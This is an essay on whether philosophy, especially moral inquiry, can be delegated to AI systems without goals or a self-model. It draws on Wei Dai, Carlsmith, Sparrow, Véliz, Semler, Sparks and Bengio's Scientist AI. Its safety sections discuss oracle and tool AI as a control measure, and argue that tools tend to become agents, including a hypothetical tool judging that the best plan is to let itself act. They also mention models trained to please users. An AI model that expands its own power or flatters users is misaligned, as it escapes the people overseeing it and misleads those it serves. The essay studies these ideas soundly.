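# Can philosophical research be delegated to AI systems that lack agency or a self-model?

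## What it would mean to hand philosophy to a system that is not an agent

Philosophical research addresses questions that have no agreed method of settlement, such as what makes a belief count as knowledge or how much animals matter morally. People do it by framing questions and by building, criticising and weighing arguments. Language models now write fluently about both of these examples, and some researchers have asked whether humans could delegate part of the work to them. A narrower proposal is to delegate it to a system that has no goals and no picture of itself. Such a system would have no motive to slant its advice, but it may also be unable to inquire well, especially into morality, if good inquiry requires caring about the outcome.

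People who write about automating philosophy tend to define philosophy by what it lacks. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, described it in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) as what people do with confusing questions when they have no other established method. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024) defines it as the attempt to find answers by thinking, without being able to observe them. Mathematicians can end a dispute with a proof, but Wei Dai suggested that no fixed number of rounds of argument may ever be enough to end one in philosophy.

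The philosopher Timothy Williamson disagrees with this picture. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) describes his view that philosophy is a science like mathematics, with no starkly different method, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. If so, AI that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on subproblems at once. The post itself considers Wei Dai more likely to be right. Even if Williamson is right about method, delegation is a problem because philosophers today have no agreed way to check an answer.

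### Agency, self-models and stakes

Agency is having goals and choosing actions to bring them about. It comes in degrees. A thermostat has very little, if any, while a person planning a career has a great deal. A self-model is a system's representation of what it is, what it believes, what it has committed itself to, and how reliable it is. An inquirer has a stake when something can go well or badly for it, so that the answer matters to it. Consciousness is having experiences, which is a separate property from the other three.

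Some of these can exist without the others, though they are easy to treat as one thing because adult humans have them all. A chess engine selects moves in order to win but contains no description of itself. A weather program could keep a table of its past errors and widen its forecasts to match, which would give it a modest self-model although it pursues nothing. A newborn baby almost certainly feels hunger and pain but has hardly any conception of itself as someone who holds beliefs. A pig has experiences, goes after food and company, and has as large a stake as any creature could in whether scientists may experiment on pigs, but it does no philosophy about that question.

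So even if moral inquiry needs consciousness, it may not need goals. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers the worry that a system unable to feel pain might fail to see why pain is bad. The blogger replies, in part, that people could then build conscious AIs to do the moral reflection. That may answer the worry, but it would not help anyone who wanted an adviser without a stake, because a system that can suffer has a stake.

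### Predictors, chat characters and agents

A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros give the example of a tiny program that stores two sentences. The first says that a physical duplicate of a person could lack consciousness, and the second says that if this is possible, a certain theory of the mind is false. The program applies a rule of logic and prints that the theory is false.

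A language model that has only been through its first stage of training is a much larger example. It has learned to continue text. Given the opening of an essay on animal experiments, it produces a likely continuation, and it will continue a pig farmer's essay as readily as an animal-rights campaigner's. The people who wrote its training text had goals and something at stake, so its output can express strong first-person conviction even if the system holds no view.

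Developers make a chat model by training such a predictor further until it responds as one consistent character, usually a helpful assistant with a name and some professed values. The chat model can describe itself and its limits, so it has at least the appearance of a self-model. Experiments would have to determine how much of a self-model underlies those descriptions.

An agent is typically the same sort of model running in a loop with tools, a memory and a task. It plans, acts, inspects the result and continues, sometimes for days. While the task lasts, it has agency in a plain sense.

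People mostly use the strongest models of late 2026 as chat characters and agents, so these models provide only indirect evidence about systems that merely predict or answer. A chat model may reason well about ethics partly because it was trained into a character, in which case a bare predictor might do worse. Poor reasoning, on the other hand, may come from training that rewarded the model for pleasing users, which a bare predictor never had.

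### A question about pigs, stage by stage

"Doing philosophy" covers several jobs, and a machine might be fit for only some of them. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, offers a useful test case in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) when he asks whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs for medical experiments. A hospital ethics committee might face this question when deciding whether surgeons may try a new heart valve in forty pigs and then kill them.

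The committee must first decide what to ask. It could ask whether the likely benefit to patients outweighs the harm to the pigs. It could also ask whether pigs have a claim against such use regardless of the benefit. If it asks only about benefit and harm, it has set aside the view that pigs have rights before hearing any argument for it.

The next step is to consider the arguments for and against the trial. The valve might save thousands of lives, and a pig's heart is close to a human heart in size. But the pigs will suffer and cannot consent. A harder argument against the trial is that some humans, including infants, have no greater mental capacities than a pig, and nobody would enrol them. Clay and Ontiveros describe tools that would plainly help here by finding and summarising literature, mapping how positions bear on one another, or simulating an opponent from the philosophical canon.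 Clay and Ontiveros intend these tools for human philosophers and say they are not concerned with building "philosophical agents".

Criticism tests what the search found. A defender of the trial can reply that infants will grow up, but this reply fails for a human whose disability is severe and permanent. The defender then needs another reason, perhaps membership of a human community, and has to explain why that is more than favouritism. The argument from benefit is weak in a different place, because it depends on how often results in pigs hold for people. Software that puts arguments into formal logic, also on Clay and Ontiveros's list, could catch a premise that uses one word in two senses.

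It is harder to picture a tool weighing principles and judgments against each other. A committee member may think it fine to eat bacon, wrong to hurt an animal without good reason, and monstrous to enrol a disabled child. Philosophers in this position aim at reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. On Carlsmith's description, intuitions carry real but limited weight, a principle's simplicity and appeal also count, and two philosophers can still favour different ways of fitting it all together. Clay and Ontiveros imagine a program that would take in hundreds or thousands of propositions and print the consistent sets. Consistency alone would leave the member free to give up either the trial or the bacon. To go further, the program would need rules about what to believe, which somebody would have to choose.

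Carlsmith separates the ability to do philosophy in a way humans would endorse on reflection from the disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability and regards the disposition as the main difficulty. The distinction applies even to a bare predictor, which could write ten fluent answers that each weigh the pig question differently, with its training and the wording of the request determining which one the committee sees.

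Finally, someone adopts a conclusion and acts on it. A committee member who decides that the pigs' suffering rules out the trial takes on a commitment that also makes it hard to defend serving pork in the hospital canteen. Wei Dai's model of philosophical reasoning includes this step. In the model, a thinker proposes ideas, evaluates them, and updates a hidden state that changes how the thinker proposes and evaluates from then on. A predictor can print "the trial is wrong" and be no different afterwards. Keeping track of one's commitments is part of having a self-model, so a system without a self-model cannot fully adopt a conclusion. Delegation may still be possible, because the committee can delegate the earlier steps and then adopt and act on a conclusion itself.

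### Three claims about delegation

The claim that a non-agentic system could do philosophy could mean that it can produce good philosophy, that its output gives people reason to believe its conclusions, or that people may act on those conclusions without working through them themselves. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

Production concerns the quality of the text. If a program with no feelings prints a new and sound objection to the argument about infants, the objection is as good as it would be from a professor. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that an AI could in principle find the correct answers to major moral questions.

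There is no agreement on what would make an answer about pigs right. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend existing moral practice to such a case, but thinks people may still care that a machine extends it their way. Bentham's Bulldog thinks one could verify what people would value under ideal conditions, so the machine's job is easier if moral facts are facts about that. But if the moral facts about pigs don't depend on what anyone would value, an excellent predictor of human judgment might reproduce a human mistake.

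A system can also produce good output for poor reasons. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, whatever the reason, while moral competence means producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model shows moral performance but not moral competence if it condemns the valve trial only because condemnation tends to follow the words "animal experiment" in its training text.

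If the system produces an argument that the committee can follow and check, the argument itself gives them a reason to believe its conclusion, and its origin hardly matters. A bare verdict, or an argument too long for anyone to check, can persuade them only if they trust its source. Philosophers call it testimony when a person asserts something and offers the assertion to others as a reason to believe it. It is unclear whether a system without goals can offer anything in that sense. A thermometer gives people reason to believe that it is cold without testifying to it, but people have checked thermometers against one another for centuries, and there is no known answer to the pig question to check a system against. Wei Dai compares philosophy to a computer that may overwrite its own answer. Even if it eventually settles on the right one, an onlooker never knows whether the current answer is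 final. He also doubts that people could be confident in machine-made philosophy before they understand philosophical reasoning much better than they do now.

Acting on an answer because of its source, without judging the argument for it, is deference. Nobody minds when patients defer to pharmacists about doses. But a committee that stops the trial because a program printed "no", and that cannot tell the patients waiting for valves why, seems to have fallen short even if "no" is correct. Its members lack moral understanding, which is a grasp of why something is right or wrong, not just that it is. Still, if half the members held shares in the company that makes the valve, deferring to a reliable outside source might be more responsible.

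### Where the idea comes from

The hope for a system without goals comes from debates about AI safety. *Thinking inside the box*, a journal article on controlling advanced AI, defines an "oracle" as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and finds considerable difficulties even with such a system. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting what he called "tool" AI. His example was Google Maps, which plans and displays a route that the user can follow or discard. A passage quoted in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes a general AI of this sort as having "no motivations and no driving utility function of any kind". According to the reference entry *tool ai*, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that tools would be similarly hard to specify and make safe.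 Yoshua Bengio later proposed a similar system, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

The call for machines that are good at philosophy has a separate history, and Wei Dai has made it most persistently. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. Humans might solve them all beforehand. If not, they might understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it into an AI that could solve them, or have an AI learn it from people. He also listed two suggestions from others: a long pause for reflection, and AIs that stay correctable by users who care about philosophy. He thought every route was likely to go wrong somewhere. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he asked why virtually nobody else was interested. An acquaintance in AI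 safety had told him that making AIs philosophically competent would not be very hard, but was too busy to publish the method.

None of these routes requires the AI to lack goals. Carlsmith, too, is largely concerned with AIs that act and will have to judge for themselves what counts as manipulation. Delegating philosophy to a non-agentic system combines this interest in philosophical competence with Karnofsky's hope for a harmless tool.

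In 2024 Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes, to draw more people into the subject. The organisers used "wisdom" to mean roughly thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. They asked, among other things, which kinds of philosophy language models are equipped to produce, and what proofs, audits or track records would let people correctly trust a machine's advice. AI Impacts reported in *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* that there were 90 entries, only one of which was obviously just the work of a language model.

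Thane Ruthenis won $6,000 for an essay that defined philosophy as deriving new ways to divide reality into domains that people can study separately. One of the judges, the philosopher Bradford Saad, thought this captured a fairly narrow part of the subject. The largest prize, $7,000, went to Rudolf Laine, who argued that much of wisdom consists in applying the stored results of past experience rather than working out a solution from scratch. Another judge, the philosopher David Manley, objected that wise people use explicit reasoning to check inherited practices before relying on them. He asked whether anyone should want systems whose apparently deep insights people trust without transparent reasoning behind them.

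## Arguments that moral inquiry needs someone with something at stake

Robert Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, imagines a son who lets a phone app decide whether doctors should keep treating his father. The father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident and left no instructions. He is a utilitarian philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he has often put his own family first. If his only child, Adam, tells the doctors to stop, Zack will most likely die and his organs could save three people. If the doctors do everything they can, he will most likely live another decade in worse health. Adam loves his father and does not know what to do. A friend tells him about an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that very accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give.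 Adam installs it, follows its advice and sleeps easily that night.

Sparrow compares Adam with two other people. Brian struggles with compound interest and uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost him. Charles's car makes a funny noise, so he takes it to a garage a friend recommends and follows the engineer's advice. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow, and if the advice is wrong, they can tell themselves that they acted sensibly on what they knew. Sparrow thinks Adam looks foolish, and hopes most readers will agree. If Adam feels remorse, it will be about his own decision rather than the app's reasoning.

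### Whose dilemma it is

Sparrow explains the difference with ideas from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita. One of his arguments is about the person who has to decide:

1. In mathematics or engineering, whatever is a consideration for one person is a consideration for anyone, so somebody else can make the decision.
2. A moral dilemma belongs to the person who faces it, and that person remains responsible for the choice no matter who gives advice.
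3. So nobody can hand a moral dilemma over to a machine.

The premises also support the conclusion that nobody can hand a moral dilemma over to another human. If Adam had phoned a wise uncle, followed his instructions without thinking further and slept just as well, he would have been just as shallow. Sparrow could accept this. He agrees that asking for moral advice can show that someone takes a decision seriously, but he objects to treating the advice as the decision. So this is a good argument against acting on a conclusion without working through it, but it doesn't show that the app's advice was bad or that Adam had no reason to believe it.

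Sparrow's other argument begins with the premise that moral advice gets much of its weight from the life and character of the person who gives it. Advice from a woman who once had to decide about her father's ventilator should carry more weight with Adam than advice from a glib acquaintance, even if they use the same words. Adam can tell the two apart by what he knows of their lives, and by their faces and voices. The second premise is that machines have no lives, faces or bodies of the kind that would let anyone tell a wise machine from a foolish one. Sparrow concludes that machines can be neither wise nor foolish, and that their advice is at most like the advice in a book. If he is right, a machine's verdict without supporting arguments gives people much less reason to believe it than the same verdict from a person with the relevant experience and character.

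But Sparrow concedes that anyone can give what he calls "theoretical" advice, because "its value is independent of its source". Explaining to Adam how to calculate expected utility is advice of this kind, and so is telling him about theories that focus on a person's character. Sparrow thinks such advice often fails to move people and is worth less than advice from experience. Still, most of what moral philosophers publish is theoretical in this sense, including the argument about infants and pigs.

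Sparrow could answer that a philosopher who knows little of life will frame problems badly. Gaita holds that sentimental or shallow thinking is itself a way of being wrong about a moral question, not just a cause of mistakes. That seems right, but a reader can often notice that an essay is sentimental without knowing anything about its author. So Sparrow's case barely weakens the claim that machines can produce good philosophy, and an argument that people can check can still give them reason to believe its conclusion.

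In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2023) replies to Sparrow with another version of Adam's story, in which an AI named Hal has observed and recorded Adam for so long that it can predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide, is running out of time, and considers tossing a coin. He would like to ask whoever knew his father best, but that is Adam himself, so he asks Hal, which knows Adam best. Hal tells him which decision fits his values and his father's. Gogoshin doubts that readers will criticise this Adam, and points out that he is still responsible for the outcome, as he would be with a human adviser.

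The new story weakens the intuition that consulting a machine is shallow in itself, but Hal's task is easier than the app's. Hal predicts what Adam would choose if he could think clearly. That is a fact about Adam, and if Adam's values are bad, Hal's advice will be bad too. Gogoshin admits that the story does not make Hal an ethical expert and that Hal may have no values of its own.

Gogoshin's remark about tea towels is more useful for the question of research. Sparrow had said that the same sentiment can be profound when a moral exemplar expresses it and banal on a tea towel. Gogoshin answers that someone could read a moral message on a tea towel without knowing who put it there, think it over, and conclude that it deserves serious attention. The reader does the judging, so the manufacturer's motive doesn't matter. A hospital committee could judge a machine's argument about pigs in the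 same way, provided its members can tell a good argument from one that merely sounds good.

### Deciding what to do and finding out what is true

Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), gave a more exact account of what makes practical questions personal. A person who wonders whether strontium is a metal is thinking about strontium. If she asks "What should I think about this question?", she could replace "I" with "anyone" without changing what she is asking. When she decides what to do, however, "anyone" cannot replace "I", because the action will be hers and her desires and deliberation will be among its causes.

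Williams was arguing against a view that goes back to Kant. It holds that anyone who reflects rationally on their own desires must come to see themselves as one agent among others, and so must favour rules that harmonise everybody's interests. Williams replied that reflection leads to an impartial standpoint when it aims at truth, because one person's true beliefs have to be consistent with everyone else's. Reflection about what to do does not aim at truth, so a person who deliberates well about her own action need not accept the result of somebody else's deliberation, however careful it was.

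He was not writing about machines, but his account suggests an argument against delegation. Only the person who will act can answer a practical question, and a system that only answers questions will not act, so it cannot answer a practical question for her. As an argument about acting on a conclusion, this seems correct. "Shall we approve the valve trial?" is a question for the committee, and a system's "no" is at most something for its members to consider.

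The reply draws on Williams's own contrast. The question "Do pigs have a claim against such use, whatever the benefit?" looks more like the question about strontium. If it has a true answer, then anyone's careful thinking about it is relevant, and so is any sound argument from a program. Williams would have resisted this. He thought that people can think in all sorts of ways in ethics, and that philosophy can do little to determine how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) reports a reading by the philosopher Miranda Fricker on which this is a kind of freedom, because reason leaves a lot open about how to live and each person may shape their own idea of a good life. If that is so, a machine trying to work out the one correct moral theory would be making a mistake, but so would a professor, because the fault would lie with the project of moral theory rather than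 with the machine's lack of a stake.

### Whether one must have felt pain

Someone could grant all this and still think that a system without feelings would be bad at moral philosophy because it could not understand what the subject is about. Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the fullest version of this worry. A moral zombie, in her sense, is a creature that behaves exactly like a human moral agent but feels nothing. It would donate to charity and betray its friends as people do, without pleasure or guilt. She considers algorithms a partial real-life example, and argues roughly as follows:

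1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, one must have felt pain.
2. Without that understanding, a being can follow instructions about pain but cannot act for moral reasons.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons and are not moral agents.

Suppose a robot offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping. Véliz argues that the robot is carrying out an instruction, and that the person's aching arms give it no reason to help, because it has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. To respond to such a reason, she thinks, someone must have felt some pleasure and pain, but not every kind. A person who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz thinks people are moved by the flinch or gladness they feel when they imagine an action's effects.

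She gives two answers to the objection that behaving like a moral agent is enough. The first is that we may never build a machine that behaves well enough, because programmers can only give it substitutes for moral reasons. A machine told never to make people cry would not vaccinate children. A programmer could add an exception for vaccines, but the next unforeseen case would need another. This is a good point about hand-written rules, but it has less force against language models, which learn from a vast number of examples and can readily explain why a nurse should vaccinate a crying child. Her second answer, which she considers more important, is that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a serious concern about who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't affect whether an argument written by a machine is any good.

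In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Jen Semler (2025) responds to Véliz more directly. She lists four capacities that a moral agent needs and argues that none of them requires conscious experience.

The first capacity is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Many of these involve no feeling. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, and neither does wanting a marker to write on a whiteboard. The next capacity is having moral concepts. A being that has never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain, but it could know that those in pain want the pain to stop and that causing pain is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

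She then discusses responding to moral reasons, which means noticing what matters morally in a situation, treating it as counting for or against an action, and being able to change one's decision accordingly. People often notice suffering because they feel for the sufferer, but they can also learn of it from a report. Feelings can mislead, which is why philosophers check their intuitions against principles.

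The fourth capacity, moral understanding, is the most important for philosophy. Semler takes her account of it from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why the valve trial is wrong (assuming it is) can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the verdict from the reasons, give the reasons for the verdict, and do both for a slightly different case, such as a trial on dogs. These are all reasoning abilities, and Semler thinks none of them requires feeling.

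Semler's human examples don't answer Véliz's point about acquaintance with pain, since everyone in them has felt something. Semler replies that it is hard to see how a little experience of one's own could make so much understanding possible. Having been sad does not make a person understand depression, and people understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although they cannot imagine being one. But she grants that nothing now in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her claim partly speculative. Her argument does mean that those who think feeling is necessary now have to explain what it adds.

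Even if Semler's defence of agents that feel nothing succeeds, it does not show that a non-agentic system could do moral philosophy. She discusses a robot that has intentions and acts on them, and she treats the capacity for action as a requirement for moral agency. A program that only answers questions could perhaps meet Hills's tests on paper, but it makes no decisions that moral reasons could change.

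Hills's tests are also hard to apply to language models. When a person explains well why something is wrong, we usually infer that she understands it. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a language model's good answers in moral cases do not show moral understanding or concern. One reason for caution is that models can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints, so they are useful for finding arguments on both sides, but their own verdicts are worth little.

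Bentham's Bulldog replies to the worry about feeling without relying on conscious AIs being built. The blogger expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training text, and notes that current models' answers already reflect the view that pointless intense pain is bad. If that is right, someone must have felt pain for moral inquiry to start, but whoever continues it need not have. Historians, similarly, write well about famines they did not live through because survivors left accounts.

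This reply works best where people have already written down what matters. If feeling were needed to notice what nobody has yet described, such as a kind of harm that only a new medical procedure could cause, Véliz's first premise would be a reason to doubt that these systems can even produce good philosophy. Philosophical argument alone is unlikely to settle how much feeling contributes to moral judgment, and studying people whose moral feelings are impaired would test this more directly. Véliz's conclusion about responsibility holds for non-agentic systems even by Semler's standards, because if the committee acts on a program's advice, its members must answer for the decision, not the program.

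### Stepping back from one's motives

According to the arguments so far, a moral inquirer needs a life, a decision to make or a capacity for pain. Jacob Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, a prize-winning essay from the AI Impacts competition, says the inquirer must be able to question their own motives. Whatever someone wants to do, and however they describe it, they can still ask whether it would be good. Sparks thinks this question is what makes a judgment moral. By asking it, people can step back from their inclinations and endorse or reject them, and their answer affects what they do.

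Sparks concludes that two common designs would not make moral judgments. The first is a machine that follows a fixed moral theory. If it treats every moral question as one about maximising welfare, it cannot question whether maximising welfare is right. The second is a machine that learns to predict what humans would judge. It cannot question its own motives either, and it risks fixing moral thought to the views of one time and place. He notes that majorities have at various times preferred to keep some people in subservient roles because of their race or gender.

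Sparks applies the same test to a proposal by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it from their behaviour. He thinks such a machine could become certain of what people want and still have no way to ask whether they ought to have it. A machine would instead need some uncertainty about its goals that never quite goes away, in his view, but he does not know what kind of uncertainty, or what should bring reflection to an end. He sees no reason to think that the task is impossible.

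Sparks is writing about general-purpose AIs that act in the world. His requirement is hard to apply to a system with no goals, because it has no motives to step back from. In his sense, then, such a system makes no moral judgments. But it also has nothing to gain from a convenient answer, which is part of what people hope to achieve by stepping back, and it could still help people who do have motives. For example, a committee member who eats bacon may not think to ask whether her view of the trial is a convenient one, and a program can generate that question for her to read.

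His worry about freezing moral thought does apply to production. A program that always returned the most common judgment of its time would be a poor philosopher. But a language model need not do that. One trained in 1780 on everything then in print could have continued an abolitionist's pamphlet, though without any commitment to it. The argument therefore gives people grounds to distrust a predictor's bare verdict, which may only reflect what most people say. It also shows that someone who can still ask "but would it be good?" has to consider the output before anyone acts on it.

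### Sincere judgments and the amoralist

Sparks's claim that the answer affects what we do is close to motivational internalism, the long-disputed view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily carries some motivation to act on it. The motivation may be weak, and other desires may outweigh it. Externalists think moral judgments motivate people only because people usually also have some suitable desire, such as the desire to be good.

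The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates the appeal of internalism with a woman, Jones, who thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. If someone argued her out of that belief, we would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists say her motivation changes with her judgment because the two are necessarily connected.

Internalism holds that sincere moral judgments motivate whoever makes them. If a non-agentic system has no motivation, then it makes no sincere moral judgments, whatever text it produces.

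Externalists reject the first premise, and their standard counterexample is the amoralist, a rational person who judges that something is wrong, understands what that means, and does not care at all. According to *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, the debate follows a fixed pattern. Internalists describe someone who uses moral language without any motivation and expect us to deny that she is making a moral judgment. Externalists reply that they can conceive of an amoralist. Internalists usually answer that such a person uses words like "wrong" only in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. For example, a criminal who wants a shorter sentence may tell the judge in a remorseful voice that he knows what he did was "wrong".

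That explanation does not fit every case. The encyclopedia describes someone who has worked for twenty years to help the sick and poor because she thinks she morally ought to. Then she decides that she has done enough. She still believes that she ought to continue, but the belief no longer moves her, and she is neither depressed nor insincere. To allow for her, some internalists now require only that a judgment have the right connection to other judgments that do motivate, such as the ones she made earlier. On one version, it is enough that beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. A language model that learned its moral vocabulary from human writing might qualify under that version, if it has beliefs at all.

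Bromwich (2013) states internalism as a thesis about judgments of the form "I morally ought to" do something, which limits what it could show about research. Philosophers who write about animal experiments mostly defend claims about what is permissible and why, and a paper need not contain any judgment about what its author ought to do. Gogoshin also points out that most everyday moral mistakes come from weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness and inattention, and that doing the right thing is usually harder than knowing what it is. If so, people too fairly often know what is right without being motivated to do it.

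Even if internalism is true, what the criminal says is still true, because what he did was wrong. A system that used all moral words in inverted commas could also produce sound arguments and true conclusions. Internalism therefore does not count against having such a system produce moral arguments, or against relying on an argument that people have checked. It does affect what a verdict given without an argument is worth, because a verdict that expresses no judgment of the system's own may not be testimony at all. It also implies that people who act on the verdict must supply the motivation themselves.

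### How the nature of morality changes the answer

How far these arguments succeed depends partly on what moral judgments are about. Lily Frank and Michał Klincewicz discuss this dependence in a paper for engineers, *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (2016). Metaethics is the study of whether there are moral facts and what people are doing when they make moral judgments.

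Moral realists think there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone believes or feels. Realism favours delegation most, because an investigator with no stake can still discover a fact. Frank and Klincewicz imagine an AI that works like a microscope for moral properties. It might do better than people, whose willingness to help each victim tends to fall as the number of victims rises. But nobody could check it directly. People would have to see how well its answers fit their other principles and judgments, then decide whether to trust it over their own considered view. A language model learns mostly from what people have written, so it could detect moral facts only through human reactions to them.

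Some realists also tie moral knowledge to motivation. On the view J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, anyone who truly grasps the good will pursue it, so an inquirer that nothing motivates could not have grasped it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that contemporary philosophers reject such a strong link. Michael Smith defends a weaker one, on which judging an action right motivates a person insofar as she is rational.

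Constructivists hold that moral principles are what reason requires, or what reasonable people would agree to under fair conditions, and do not exist independently of people. In T. M. Scanlon's version, which Williams discusses, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for free and informed agreement. A system with nothing at stake could not be a party to such an agreement, but it could still work out which rules people would have reason to reject, much as a lawyer can draft a contract she will never sign. To do that well, it would have to know what people care about, but it would not have to care about the same things. Having something at stake is also not enough to make anyone a party, since pigs have a stake but need someone who can reason to represent them. Williams notes that contractual theories include animals only by extension.

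Expressivists hold that calling the valve trial wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval and does not describe a fact. According to the encyclopedia, the main argument for such views is that moral judgments necessarily motivate and beliefs alone cannot, so moral judgments are not beliefs. If that is correct, a system without attitudes has none to express when it prints "the trial is wrong." It could predict people's attitudes, as Frank and Klincewicz suggest when they compare a simulation of moral judgment to a weather-forecasting model, but it would not itself disapprove of anything.

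Expressivism therefore best supports the idea that moral judgment needs someone who cares. Even so, something that does not care could do much of the work that goes into a judgment. A committee member might learn from a program that her disapproval of the trial rests on a false belief about how well results in pigs apply to people, or that it conflicts with her attitude to eating pigs. She would then have to decide whether she still disapproved.

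## Arguments that research needs goals and a self-model

Even if moral inquiry does not require feeling, a system without goals might be unable to do research on any subject. Researchers constantly decide what to read, which objection to pursue and when to give up. If those decisions need goals, a non-agentic system would be as poor at the philosophy of mathematics as at ethics. A system without a self-model might also be unable to do research, because a philosopher who cannot keep track of what she has claimed, or how often she is wrong, will struggle to develop a long argument.

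### Choosing what to think about next

In the passage on Google Maps that Gwern quotes, Holden Karnofsky says that a tool and an agent differ in the last step. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. The tool then displays the result for a person to consider, while the agent takes the action. Gwern objects that the calculation itself involves many choices, and that a system that makes them well will calculate better.

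For example, a fixed clinical trial of four treatments gives each one the same number of patients. An adaptive trial uses results as they arrive to assign more patients to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate, and it may stop early. Gwern reports that such designs can improve on even allocation by 50% or more. The essay extends the point to choosing which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to look up. The methods that teach a system to act can also teach it to make these choices.

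Philosophers also change their plans in response to what they find. Suppose a philosopher has a month to work on whether doctors may experiment on pigs. She starts with the argument about infants and finds that every reply depends on what it is to belong to a human community, so she drops the rest of her plan and works on that question instead. A system working through a fixed list of ten questions would spend most of the month on questions that no longer mattered.

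Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting, which makes it a tool. As Gwern notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also concerns only how well the best systems could perform, while people who want a tool mostly worry about whether they could trust the agent.

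Gwern counts very small choices as actions, such as a neural network's use of attention to give some parts of its input more weight than others. By that standard, a bare language model acts thousands of times while continuing an essay, although it isn't pursuing anything. So the argument shows that good inquiry needs selection, but a system can select without having goals for the wider world. It could, for instance, always take the step that would most reduce its uncertainty about the question it was given. That is a kind of goal, but it gives the system no motive to make the hospital approve the trial.

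Some writers doubt that the goals would stay so narrow. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. *Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason. If an owner asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, the most useful resource may be the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could refuse, but might agree if they badly wanted the result.

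Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, is more concerned with invention. In *Response to Blake Richards*, he imagines an AI that could use AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. If AlphaFold doesn't exist, the AI reads papers and textbooks and tries to invent it. Nobody could give it a list of steps, because anyone able to write the list would already have done most of the inventing. The AI has to form a plan, find where the plan fails and work out what to learn next. Byrnes expects agents to have creative ideas in a way that non-agentic systems cannot.

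This is hard to test because, as Byrnes points out, no particular task measures the ability to figure out a new domain on the fly, since the AI may already know how to do that task. The difficulty is at least as great in philosophy, where an objection that looks new to the user may come from an obscure article in the model's training data.

Philosophers often invent concepts. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize essay from the AI Impacts competition, Ruthenis distinguishes applying concepts from deriving them. Estimating how a reactor fault would affect energy policy may be complicated, but it uses concepts that already exist. Deriving a concept requires finding a new way to divide up a subject, which seems to involve trying many divisions, partly at random, and keeping one that works in case after case. Phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to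 release, failed this test. Metals gain weight when they burn, so chemists had to give phlogiston a negative weight in metals and a positive weight elsewhere.

The case for goals is strongest when the inquirer has to work out the test for a good answer along the way, which is common in philosophy. A philosopher who proposes a new way to classify harms, for example, has to judge whether it makes anything clearer, and may change her mind about what "clearer" means as she goes. If a test is already available, as it was for chemists who could weigh their materials, a program can generate and discard candidates without wanting anything.

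### An inquirer that only estimates probabilities

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out the design of Scientist AI in detail. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, the same year to develop it. The proposal divides agency into intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, do nothing except answer questions, and have no preferences about what happens. It would work roughly as follows:

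1. A "world model" proposes theories that could explain the observations. The theories consist of statements about causes and effects.
2. It weighs each theory T against the data D using Bayes' rule, P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T). The first factor is how probable the data would be if the theory were true. The second, the prior, shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory. If it halves with each extra bit, a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable.
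3. An "inference machine" estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X by averaging over the theories, P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D).
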